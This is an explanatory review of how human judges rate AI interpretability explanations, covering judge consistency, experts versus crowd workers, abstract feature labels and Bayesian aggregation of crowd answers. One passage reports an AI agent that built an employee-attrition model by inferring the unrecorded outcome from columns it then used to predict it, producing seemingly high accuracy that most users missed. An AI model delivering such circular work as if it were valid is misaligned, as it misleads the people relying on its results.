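Judges' answers in interviews can suggest that they have different standards, but people can also find good reasons for marks they gave carelessly. A split-half test checks whether a judge differs from the others in the same way on both halves of the items.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) used this test on ratings of emotional situations. Each participant imagined 30 situations and answered 17 questions about each one on an 11-point scale, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it required. After the researchers removed careless participants, 41 people remained, with an average of 3.7 ratings per situation. Agreement was modest, with an ICC of 0.441 for the average rating, which corresponds to about 0.18 for a single person's rating.

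The test had four steps:

1. For each situation, the researchers calculated how far a person's answers to the 17 questions were from the average answers of the other people who had rated it.
2. They split that person's situations into two random halves and averaged these differences within each half.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two halves, and repeated the process for 20 random splits.
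4. They shuffled the ratings between people and ran the test again to see what would happen by chance.

The correlation was 0.659 with the real data and −0.016 after shuffling, so people had stable habits. These habits were not just a matter of strictness, because the correlation was still 0.659 after the researchers subtracted each person's average, and 0.691 after they also allowed for how widely each person spread their marks. For example, one person may tend to see more effort in situations than other people do, and another may see more unfairness.

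The researchers conclude that the differences between people are largely structured rather than noise. This seems too strong, because each half averages about 15 situations and averaging removes much of the noise. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, a correlation of 0.659 between averages of 15 situations corresponds to about 0.11 between single situations. Most of a person's difference from the others on a single situation may therefore be noise or a reaction to that situation.

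Researchers could use the same test on explanations. If a judge's marks are 0.6 points below the other judges' on a random 20 explanations and 0.5 points below on another 20, that judge is probably stricter. If the marks on the second 20 are 0.5 points above the others' instead, the difference is probably noise. The test can't show who is right, because a judge who always makes the same mistake will also differ consistently from the others.

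### Are experts right more often?

To measure judges' accuracy, researchers need items with known answers or known faults. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent tended to infer this from other columns and then use the same columns to predict it. The resulting model could appear at least 90% accurate, but that figure did not show whether it could predict who would actually leave.

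Fifteen people produced a model, and 11 of them produced one with this flaw without noticing it. These were seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%), but the sample is too small for that difference to mean much. Only two people showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw, and both were experts.

Expertise did not guarantee that people understood their own model. Experts averaged 51% on questions about their work, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Ma and colleagues found that these three had left most of the work to the agent.

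In a separate task without AI, participants reviewed a finished analysis that contained planted faults. More than half noticed most of the faults visible in the text. But nobody noticed that correlations close to zero did not support the written interpretation, which they could have found by comparing the text with the numbers. Someone who checks a feature label has to compare the label with the passages in a similar way. However, these participants were not validating explanations, and Ma and colleagues measured expertise by asking people about their own experience and confidence.

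Expert knowledge could make some judgments worse. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes earlier research by Han and colleagues, who found that lay people trusted explanations that accurately represented the model, while subject experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia partly from the type of scanner that took the X-ray. A doctor might reject a correct explanation of this because the scanner is medically irrelevant, even though the explanation reveals a serious fault in the model.

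### Comparing experts with crowd workers

Direct comparisons of experts and crowd workers on explanations of AI models are scarce. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) comes close by comparing novices and experts who used software that explains a model's predictions. Novices rated the explanations more positively, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of missing detail. Like the ratings of answers about neural networks, this comparison measures how strict the judges are, not how accurate they are.

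There is more evidence about other kinds of AI evaluation. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average marks than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The median weighted kappa between the two groups was 0.33. The researchers suggest that crowd workers lacked training in the frameworks that defined these components, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the terms meant.

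*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) studied judgments of text that language models write from retrieved documents. Krippendorff's alpha for crowd workers averaged 0.19, and rose to 0.41 without roughly the least competent quarter of them. On a sample of 30 items, experts agreed more than crowd workers, but neither group's votes were reliable. Experts also chose the neutral option more often, so the two groups may have used the middle of the scale differently, much like the clinicians who differed in how readily they called ties.

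#### Two reliable groups that disagree

Two groups of judges can each give reliable ratings that barely correlate with the other group's. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news-article summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for experts and 0.83 for crowd workers. But the two groups' averages correlated at only 0.04 for coherence, and at no more than 0.072 on any of the four criteria.

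The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings. For crowd workers, the system explained about 1%, no more than expected by chance, while the article explained 11% to 16%. The crowd workers' ratings are therefore of little use for finding the best system, however reliable they are, although this does not prove that the experts were right.

It is also unclear why the groups differed so much. Narayanan rules out summary length and random noise, and suggests looking at how the original researchers collected the ratings. A clerical error is one possibility worth checking. If someone had matched the crowd workers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the ratings would still be reliable and depend on the article, but they would not depend on the system.

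The two groups also followed different procedures. Crowd workers rated once, with an alpha of 0.49. Experts rated twice, seeing one another's marks before the second round, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round, experts agreed slightly less than the crowd workers did, so comparing only the final figures would probably overstate the effect of expertise.

### When to recruit experts, lay judges or both

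Lay judges are a reasonable choice when they can check an explanation by reading the evidence, for example to see whether every passage mentions a bridge or a tunnel. They are also the right people to ask whether an explanation is clear to a lay audience, because an expert may not notice that a technical label is hard to understand.

Lay judges may need help with harder questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew how to solve a problem could check the AI's answer without an explanation. People who were less sure did best, and were least likely to trust a wrong answer, when they saw points for and against the AI's answer. Researchers could show lay judges a reason to accept a label and a reason to reject it.

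Experts are worth the extra cost when judging the evidence requires specialist knowledge. A lay judge can't easily tell whether a feature responds to all kidney disease or only to acute kidney injury. But the expertise has to match the question, and some explanations need two kinds of expert. A doctor can say whether a passage describes acute kidney injury, while an interpretability researcher is more likely to know that the strongest activations may give a misleading picture of the feature.

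When it isn't clear whether expertise matters, researchers can have experts and lay judges rate the same small sample of explanations, including some with known faults. If lay judges find the faults as often as experts do, lay judges can rate the rest. If experts find more faults, that is a reason to recruit experts. If experts only give lower marks but are no better at telling faulty explanations from good ones, they may just be stricter.

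Researchers should use the same instructions and procedure for both groups and report how they defined expertise. For each group, they should report the number of judges, the average mark, agreement within the group, and accuracy on items with known answers. They should also report how well the groups agree with each other. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their standards before they begin, which would make any differences easier to understand.

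Averaging beginners' and experts' marks together can hide these differences or create a false one. Based on each group's average marks for the picture classifier, a panel of six beginners and three experts would give the answers an average of 4.18, while three beginners and six experts would give them 3.97. If researchers used the first panel for one explanation method and the second for another, the first method would appear 0.22 points better even if the explanations were identical.

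## Concrete and abstract concepts

Some labels are harder to check than others, whoever the judges are. A judge can see whether a passage contains the word "she", but has to interpret the passage to decide whether it involves deception. If people agree less about abstract labels, averaging agreement over all labels will hide the difference.

### A ladder of labels

Psychologists usually call a word concrete if it refers to something people can perceive with their senses. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a set of ratings of Italian and English words, uses this definition. An expert glossary, *What we mean when we say semantic*, defines abstract words as those that people understand mainly through language, with some help from inner experience such as emotion. People largely agree on how abstract most words are.

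These definitions don't quite suit feature labels. A plural noun is abstract in the sense that nobody can touch it, but anyone who knows English grammar can find one on a page. It is more useful to classify labels by how much judges have to infer beyond the words in the passage.

| Label | What the judge has to infer |
|---|---|
| The word "she" | Nothing, because the word is either there or not |
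| People named Robert | Whether the name belongs to a person and not, say, a street |
| Plural nouns | The word's grammatical role ("runs" is a noun in "ski runs" but a verb in "she runs") |
| Transit infrastructure | What a thing is for (a bridge may carry a railway or only a garden path) |
| Quality, reliability or suitability | What the writer thinks of something, and whether the praise is strong enough to count |
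| Deception | What one person believed and wanted another to believe |

Suppose a passage reads "He told her the car had never been in an accident" and then stops. One judge may suspect a lie, while another may see an ordinary sale. Neither can check, because the passage doesn't include what the seller knew.

A feature's label only roughly indicates how much of a passage affects its activation. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) measures how widely the influence on a feature's activation is spread over a passage. The feature for people named Robert scored 0.98 bits, and one for phrases about quality, reliability or suitability scored 1.50. But a feature for phrases about product selection and suitability scored 4.52, although its label sounds no more abstract than the one about quality. A judge who read only the words next to the highlighted token would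 probably miss much of what activates that feature.

### Concrete and abstract labels for the same icons

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how image models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face and flames. To check the data, three people judged each of 100 icons. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the abstract label fitted, and marked which of ten concrete words, such as "fire", named something they could not see in the icon. As a control, people also judged the same icons with random labels and words.

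| | Icon's own labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit of the abstract label (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 1.85 |
| Average number of concrete words missing (out of 10) | 0.68 | 8.36 |

People accepted 93% of the icons' own concrete words, while the abstract labels averaged just under 4, "moderately related". The two scales differ, but the published standard errors allow a rough comparison. Relative to the spread of the answers, the gap between real and random labels was a little over twice as large for the concrete words as for the abstract labels. Part of this difference comes from adding up answers about ten words, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

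Neither result measures how much the judges agreed with each other, and Ding and colleagues report no kappa or alpha. They explain that concepts with a familiar symbol often got high ratings and that ambiguous concepts lowered the average. The judges may have disagreed about the ambiguous icons or agreed that those labels fitted poorly.

A second part of the study comes closer to measuring agreement. Three people classified each of 375 concepts as a visible property, a visible thing, writing or an inferred meaning in the icon, or said they couldn't tell. For 319 concepts (85%), at least two of the three chose the same one of the first four answers. Choosing among the five answers at random would have produced such a majority for about 42% of concepts.

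A majority needs only two of the three judges, though. Ding and colleagues also don't give separate figures for visible things and inferred meanings, so we can't tell whether people agreed less about the abstract ones. They chose abstract concepts that are fairly easy to picture, leaving out words such as "truth", so agreement might be lower for other abstract labels.

### Narrow range or real disagreement

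People seem to rate abstract concepts less reliably. In an earlier experiment, about 24 people rated each of 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly they related the word to colour or emotion. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used these ratings to estimate how closely the average ratings of two groups of this size would correlate. The estimated correlation was 0.871 for all 751 words and 0.751 for the 378 most abstract. It was 0.870 for random halves of the list, so the smaller number of words does not explain the lower correlation for abstract words.

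These figures are for group averages. By the usual formula, they correspond to roughly 0.22 and 0.11 for one person's ratings, so a single judge's reliability would fall by about half. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, argues for studying the differences between people that such averages hide.

Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the fall in reliability for abstract words to a narrower range of scores, which can lower reliability even if judges disagree no more than they do about other words. On the colour dimension, for example, people presumably rate "tomato" much higher than "justice", but most abstract words probably get similarly low ratings.

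The reliability of a single rating is roughly B/(B + W). B is the variance between the items' true averages, and W is the variance between different judges' ratings of the same item. Reliability can therefore fall because B is smaller or because W is larger, as in this invented example:

| | B | W | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Abstract labels, if they are more alike | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
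| Abstract labels, if judges disagree more | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The random halves rule out the number of words as the cause of the fall from 0.871 to 0.751, but they don't rule out greater disagreement about abstract words. If W stayed the same, B would have to be about 55% lower to explain the fall. This is plausible. When Chlapanis and colleagues compared language models' ratings with people's, the correlation also fell for abstract words, mostly on individual sensory dimensions, where abstract words are most likely to get similar ratings.

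Researchers who collect ratings of explanations can separate the two causes by reporting B and W for concrete and abstract labels. If W is the same for both, judges disagree no more about the abstract labels than about the concrete ones, even if the ICC is lower. However, ratings near the end of a scale have little room to differ, so W could be small for abstract words on the colour dimension just because nearly everyone answers 1 or 2.

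Another experiment that Chlapanis and colleagues reanalysed shows no such fall. People listed properties of words, and coders sorted the properties into four categories, such as situations. The estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.924 for abstract words and 0.920 for concrete ones. This seems to conflict with *CONcreTEXT norms*, which reports that people agree more about the properties of concrete words. The results may differ because the studies define agreement differently. If one person lists "courtroom" for "justice" and another lists "protest", they have named different properties, but a coder might put both under situations.

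### What people notice when a concept is too general

A feature label usually has to generalise, because the passages differ from one another. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people recognise a good generalisation. A simulated AI classified 60 railway scenes as dangerous or not, and explained each decision with five image snippets that supposedly represented what it had seen in the scene. Thirty-three people without railway expertise rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

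The table describes the snippets for a scene in which someone walks on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all scenes.

| Type of explanation | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| General | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on tracks, beside them or away from them | 39.9 |
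| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller expected the general explanations to do as well as the precise ones, because being on the tracks is dangerous whatever a person is doing there. Instead, participants rated them lower, and no differently from explanations that consistently showed the wrong action. Participants were much more sensitive to errors about where people were relative to the tracks.

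People also wrote their own labels for the snippets. They mentioned the relation to the tracks in 94% of labels for both precise and general explanations. They mentioned the action in 56% of labels for precise explanations and 37% for general ones. Some people almost never mentioned actions, while others often did. When explaining their ratings, people sometimes complained that the snippets were too varied or not precise enough, but never that they were too precise.

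Judges of feature labels could make similar errors. They might mark down a correct general label because the passages look too varied, or accept a label that is wrong about a detail they didn't notice.

Müller reports no agreement statistic, but the spread of people's average ratings gives some indication of how much they agreed. When people agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, the standard deviation was 8.9 for precise explanations, 12.5 for general ones and 23.5 for irrelevant ones. The smaller spread for precise explanations may mean that people agreed more about them, or it may reflect their high average rating of 91 out of 100, which left little room for ratings to differ.

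When people thought the AI's decision was wrong, they gave precise, general and wrong-action explanations similarly low ratings. Researchers studying whether people agree about an explanation should therefore ask about it separately from the decision.

### Comparing written descriptions

Judges who write their own descriptions may see the same pattern but describe it at different levels of abstraction. In 2022, researchers published 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in image models. Three crowdworkers described each neuron after seeing the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. For one neuron, the first person mentioned whiskers and flowers, the second mentioned rows of thin lines, and the third mentioned lines spreading out from a centre.

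The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. Average scores for the seven models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, on a scale where identical texts score 1. These scores can't be compared with kappa, and they don't show whether people saw the same pattern. The three descriptions of the neuron share few words, but all could refer to the same fan of thin lines. "Plural nouns" and "singular nouns" are similar as texts, although they describe different words.

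The researchers trained software to write descriptions, which scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human descriptions for four of the models. Each score was higher than the one for agreement between people on the same model. The higher scores don't necessarily show that the software described the neurons better. Its descriptions were shorter and used far fewer different words, and a short, common phrase may resemble many descriptions without describing any particular neuron well. The researchers may also have combined the three human descriptions differently in the two comparisons.

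A more direct test would be to give people each description with a new set of images and ask which images it fits. If people choose the same images for two descriptions, the descriptions mean much the same thing in practice, even if they are worded differently.

### Broad labels that everyone accepts

Judges may also agree about an abstract label because it is so broad that it fits almost anything. In Ding and colleagues' study, people said how a concrete concept, such as "fire", helped communicate an icon's abstract label. Among pairs with a majority answer, people found a specific connection for 75% of the real pairs, but also for 23% of the deliberately mismatched pairs.

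A label can be accurate but too broad. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 distinct labels among those an expert wrote for 722 features in the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and the label "Plural nouns" covered 101 features in two language models.

If judges check each of those 101 features and see plural nouns in every active passage, they may correctly agree every time that the label fits. But someone who reads "plural nouns" still can't tell which of the features it refers to. The expert's notes show that the features differ, with some active in scientific or coding contexts and another in algebra. McCann calculates that, on average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

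The same label may be correct for several features. For example, a model may represent plural nouns at several layers, as McCann acknowledges. The collection also contains many features from the same area of grammar, so a random sample might have fewer repeated labels. But McCann counted only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels although they mean nearly the same thing.

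Most automated tests miss the problem because they check only whether a label predicts where one feature is active. McCann proposes a test, so far without results, that compares each feature with others that are active on many of the same texts:

1. Choose a passage that activates the feature but not its neighbour, and another that activates only the neighbour.
2. Show a judge both passages with the feature's label.
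3. Ask which passage fits the label better.

McCann designed this for an automated judge, but people could do it too. If both passages contain plural nouns, a judge who sees the label "plural nouns" can only guess and will be right about half the time. A judge who sees "plural nouns in scientific writing" might do better. Judges would probably agree less than when asked only whether the label fits, but their agreement would be better evidence of whether the label identifies the feature.

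McCann also suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it. This takes less work, but it would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 even if that label were the best possible description of all 101 features.

### An experiment on abstraction and agreement

Very little research measures agreement about the same features while varying how abstract the labels are. The word ratings compare different words, and the icon study asked one question about the concrete words and another about the abstract label. Liu and colleagues found more agreement on pass verdicts than on relation labels, but these were different questions, not different levels of abstraction.

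A direct test could use 60 features and 12 judges:

1. Write three labels for each feature. A feature that is active on bridges and tunnels could have the labels "the words 'bridge' and 'tunnel'", "bridges and tunnels", and "transit infrastructure".
2. Choose ten passages for each label, five that should match it and five near misses. For "transit infrastructure", a near miss might be a passage about bus drivers' pay.
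3. Divide the judges into three groups of four. Each group sees every feature once, with 20 labels at each level, and no group sees two labels for the same feature.
4. Ask whether each passage matches the label.
5. Compare raw agreement and kappa for the three levels, with confidence intervals based on resampling whole features.

Each judge would make 600 decisions. Keeping the number of matching passages equal prevents kappa from falling just because one answer is rare. The groups should have a similar mix of expertise, since Chouman and colleagues found that experts were stricter than beginners. Researchers could also record which passages activate the feature, to check whether a label that people apply consistently is also correct.

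If agreement falls as labels become more abstract, the features can't be the cause, because they are the same at every level. The passages might be the cause, since some near misses are harder to judge than others. A second team could check this by writing another set of passages. Researchers could also include features that score low and high on how widely their influences are spread over a passage. If agreement is lower for the high-scoring features even with simple labels, abstract wording is not the only source of difficulty.

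### Making abstract labels easier to judge

Researchers can give judges a definition with borderline cases. For "deception", the definition might require that someone tries to make another person believe something the first person thinks is false. The borderline cases could show whether to count a bluff in poker, a lie told by a character in a novel, or a seller's silence about a fault.

Definitions probably help most when people disagree about where a concept's boundaries lie. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) finds that people who label emotions in text differ both in where they draw these boundaries and in how readily they apply labels. A judge who readily applies the label "deception" may continue to do so after reading its definition.

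Giving judges a definition also narrows what their agreement measures. Judges who have read a page of instructions may agree closely on what counts as "deception", but an overseer who sees only the word may understand it differently. The definition should therefore stay with the label wherever people use it.

Another approach is to split an abstract label into parts that judges can check. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes how people can interpret the same phrase differently. If someone asks for a poster that is "visually appealing for a five-year-old", one person may think of bright colours and cartoons, and another of bold shapes and less text. Asking about colour and text separately would show where they differ.

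For "deception", judges could answer four questions:

- Does someone make a claim or hide a fact?
- Does the passage show that the claim is false or the fact is true?
- Does the passage show that the person knew this?
- Does the passage show that the person wanted to mislead someone?

The answers would show whether judges disagree about the facts or about the person's intentions. But if two judges agree 90% of the time on each question, and their disagreements are independent, they would give the same answers to all four questions only 66% of the time. Researchers also need a rule for combining the answers, and the rule may exclude cases that people recognise as deception. For example, a strict rule would exclude a passage that strongly hints at a lie but doesn't show that the speaker knew the truth.

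Researchers can also report agreement separately for each level of abstraction. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) similarly reports agreement for each dimension on which three people rated about 300 items. The ICC for a single rating was 0.746 for observable behaviour, 0.700 for inner-life content and 0.809 for beliefs and judgments, but only 0.158 for dependence on the human world. An average over the dimensions would have hidden the low figure. The results also suggest that people can reliably rate things they cannot observe directly.

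Reporting agreement separately for each level requires more data. If researchers divide 90 labels equally among three levels, each confidence interval will be about 1.7 times as wide as the one for the whole set. Someone also has to assign each label to a level, preferably before seeing the ratings. Otherwise they might be tempted to call a label abstract because the judges disagreed about it.

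## How many judges to use and how to combine their answers

Even a concrete label such as "lizard" is hard to check when few images contain a lizard. Suppose a judge looks at 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a lizard, and answers wrongly 13% of the time. The judge will recognise about 9 of the 10 lizards, but will also wrongly report a lizard in about 129 of the other 990 images. Although 87% of all the judge's answers are right, only about 6% of the yes answers are.

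Asking more judges helps. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the concept is present once several judges have answered:

odds after = odds before × [(1 − e)/e]^(y − n)

Here e is the judges' error rate, y is the number who say yes and n is the number who say no. The odds before anyone answers are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. With an error rate of 13%, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The table also shows an error rate of 23%, at which each yes multiplies the odds by only 3.3.

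| Judges who say yes, with none saying no | Chance of a lizard, 13% error rate | Chance of a lizard, 23% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 56% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% |

The formula assumes that judges make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. A yes and a no cancel out, so two yes answers and one no give the same 6% chance as a single yes.

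False positives can also make a good description look poor. Suppose a neuron is equally active on all 10 lizard images and inactive on the rest, so its activity has a correlation of 1 with the presence of a lizard. If researchers use one judge's answers instead of the truth, the correlation falls to about 0.21. If half the images contained lizards, the same error rate would lower it only to 0.74. Adding more images would make the estimate of 0.21 more precise but would not move it closer to 1.

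### A crowdsourced study of image neurons

The 13% comes from a test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose five neurons from an image classifier and gave each a clear label such as "lizard". Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each of 300 images per neuron. The researchers then compared the answers with the existing labels in ImageNet, the photo collection the images came from.

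The researchers wanted to know whether a description matches a neuron's activity on all images, not only on those that activate it most. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of the described concept. Each answer about one image cost 0.4 cents, so having three judges look at all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per description.

A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no lizards at all. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which favours the images that matter most to the correlation:

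1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, estimates whether each image contains the concept.
2. A computer multiplies this estimate by the neuron's activity, after rescaling both to an average of zero. The larger the product, positive or negative, the better the image's chance of selection.
3. Judges see 15 of the selected images at a time and pick out those that contain the concept.
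4. The calculation corrects for the uneven selection. If an image had 20 times its usual chance of selection, the answer about it counts one twentieth as much.

In the test, this was about as accurate as random sampling with 30 times as many images. Combining the judges' answers by Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimates as the starting odds, cut the cost by a further factor of about five. For the main study, Oikarinen and colleagues used 2 judges per image and 90 images per neuron. They compared five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two models, for a total of 1,000 neuron-description pairs and a cost of $720.

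The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), has a larger test, a higher error rate and smaller savings.

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the test | 5 | 10 |
| Images per neuron in the test | 300 | 600 |
| Judges' error rate | 13% | About 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Saving from combining answers by Bayes' rule | About 5 times | About 3 times |
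| Judges per image in the main study | 2 | 3 |
| Images per neuron in the main study | 90 | 180 |
| Expected error in the correlation, using SigLIP's estimates | About 12% | About 20% |
| Cost of 1,000 pairs | $720 | $2,160 |

The newer figures are a better basis for planning a study. The researchers expected a larger error than before, even though they collected three times as many answers per description. Even 23% may be too low for other descriptions, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" from the main study, because both tests used concepts that the researchers considered fairly unambiguous.

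The saving from importance sampling also depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a simulation with 180 images per neuron. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error was 9% with importance sampling and 68% with random sampling. For concepts that it barely recognised, the error was 27% with either method. Importance sampling therefore helps least with concepts that automated models miss, which are the ones that most need human judges.

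### Averages, majority votes and Bayes' rule

Oikarinen and colleagues compared three ways to combine yes-or-no answers. An average is the share of judges who say yes. A majority vote counts the concept as present if more than half say yes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present, which depends on the judges' error rate and on the prior, the probability before anyone has answered. This table shows the results for three judges with an error rate of 13%.

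| Answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayes, prior of 1% | Bayes, prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 0.33 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 3 no | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

Averaging the judges' answers doesn't require an estimate of the error rate, and it preserves the difference between a split vote and a unanimous one. But it gives a yes vote the same weight whether the concept is common or rare.

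A majority vote ignores how close the vote was. It works well when judges are usually right and both answers are common. In the lizard example, though, a majority of three judges would still see a lizard in about 46 of the 990 images without one. With two judges, a majority vote requires both to say yes, so adding a third judge can make the rule more lenient.

Bayes' rule makes the best use of the answers if its assumptions are correct. For the neuron that responds perfectly to lizards, combining three judges' answers would give a correlation of 0.35 with averaging, 0.39 with a majority vote and 0.71 with Bayes' rule. Counting a lizard as present only when all three judges say yes would give 0.70. Most of the advantage in this example therefore comes from requiring stronger evidence for a rare concept, which researchers can do without Bayes' rule.

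In the first version's tests, Bayes' rule with the same prior for every image did about as well as a majority vote, possibly because importance sampling had already made the concepts more common among the selected images. The fivefold saving came from using SigLIP's estimate for each image as its prior.

### Whether errors are uniform and independent

Errors are unlikely to be uniform across images, because a lizard in full view is easier to recognise than one half hidden under a leaf. The judges in the published test also agreed too often for their errors to be both uniform and independent. If two judges each had an independent 23% chance of error on every image, kappa couldn't exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but the measured Fleiss' kappa was 0.395. Some images probably misled several judges. In other cases the judges may have been right and the ImageNet label wrong, since the researchers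 acknowledge some errors in those labels.

Shared mistakes can undo much of the benefit of extra judges. Suppose 20 of the 990 images without a lizard show salamanders, and every judge mistakes them for lizards. An image with three yes answers then has only a 23% chance of containing a lizard, instead of 75%.

The researchers also tried a version of Bayes' rule in which each combination of image and concept has its own error rate. They fitted a distribution of error rates to the judges' answers, with an average of 23%. In that distribution, about one combination in eight has an error rate above 50%, and for those combinations extra judges would make a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Even so, this version was slightly less accurate than the simple one. The researchers suggest that nine answers may be too few to estimate an error rate for a single image. Their result is a good reason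 to use the simple version, but it doesn't show that every combination has the same error rate.

Judges also differ in accuracy, and researchers can use control items to estimate each judge's error rate. A yes from a judge who is wrong 5% of the time multiplies the odds that yes is the right answer by 19, compared with 2.3 for a judge who is wrong 30% of the time.

It also helps to measure misses and false alarms separately, because for rare concepts a judge who rarely gives false alarms can be more useful than one who misses nothing. If a judge misses 30% of lizards but wrongly sees one in only 2% of other images, a yes multiplies the odds that the image contains a lizard by 0.70/0.02, or 35. A single yes from this judge would raise the chance of a lizard from 1% to 26%.

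### When a model supplies the prior

Using SigLIP's estimates as the prior makes the result depend partly on the model, and an extreme estimate can outweigh two judges who agree with each other. In the first version, the researchers limited these estimates to between 0.001 and 0.999. If SigLIP gives an image the lowest value and both judges say it contains a lizard, the final probability that it does is only 4%, assuming the judges have an error rate of 13%. If SigLIP gives the highest value and both judges say no, the probability is 96%.

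Oikarinen and colleagues call this a hybrid evaluation and also report results without SigLIP's estimates as the prior. The table gives each method's average score across the two models in the published study.

| Method of describing neurons | Majority vote | Bayes, same prior for every image | Bayes, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
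| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations ranked first every time. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activity. But its lead over CLIP-Dissect was about four times as large with the SigLIP prior as with the same prior for every image. The difference was statistically significant for both models with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.002 and 0.004) but for neither without it (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

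The version of Linear Explanations in this study learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP as the prior may favour it. The researchers found similar results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but a newer model from the same family may have the same bias. The other columns are better evidence that people preferred Linear Explanations' descriptions, and they support its lead over the other three methods more clearly than its lead over CLIP-Dissect.

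The SigLIP prior made the scores more accurate in the test with known labels. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per description without the prior, or 100 combined with it. The main study collected 540 answers per description, so on clear concepts, people alone would probably have been slightly less accurate than SigLIP alone. The researchers recommend relying on SigLIP when there are fewer than about 100 answers, combining it with people for 100 to 1,000, and using people alone above that.

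This is sensible advice for getting an accurate score cheaply. But researchers who want to say that people confirmed a description should report the human answers separately. They also can't use the combined score to show that SigLIP agrees with people, since the score is partly based on SigLIP's output.

### The reliability of an average

The judges in the main study agreed less than those in the test. Fleiss' kappa was 0.274 for one model's neurons and 0.191 for the other's. The researchers attribute this partly to careless answers and partly to unclear descriptions, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". An average over several judges can still be fairly reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability:

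R = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one judge's answers and m is the number of judges. For yes-or-no answers, Fleiss' kappa is close to r. With r = 0.191, the average of three judges' answers has a reliability of 0.41, and reaching 0.80 requires 17 judges.

The average can be reliable because differences between judges partly cancel out. When r is 0.191, differences between images account for about 19% of the variance in single answers, and differences between judges' answers to the same image account for the other 81%. Averaging over 17 judges divides that 81% by 17, leaving about 4.8, so the images account for 19.1/(19.1 + 4.8), or 80%, of the variance in the averages. Agreement between any two judges is still as poor as before.

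A paper that reports a reliability of 0.80 should therefore include the number of judges that figure applies to. If someone later has only one person check each description, the relevant reliability is 0.191.

With better judges, fewer are needed. Three of the study's authors judged 150 images for each of the 10 test neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the crowd workers. By the formula, the average of five crowd workers' answers would be about as reliable as one author's answers. The authors may have been more careful, but they may also have shared an understanding of the task that other people lack.

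The formula assumes that new judges are similar to the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Averaging can't remove a mistake that every judge makes about an image, and the formula counts that mistake as a real property of the image. A different kind of judge can also change the result completely. Narayanan's experts and crowd workers each produced reliable average ratings, but the two groups' averages were almost unrelated.

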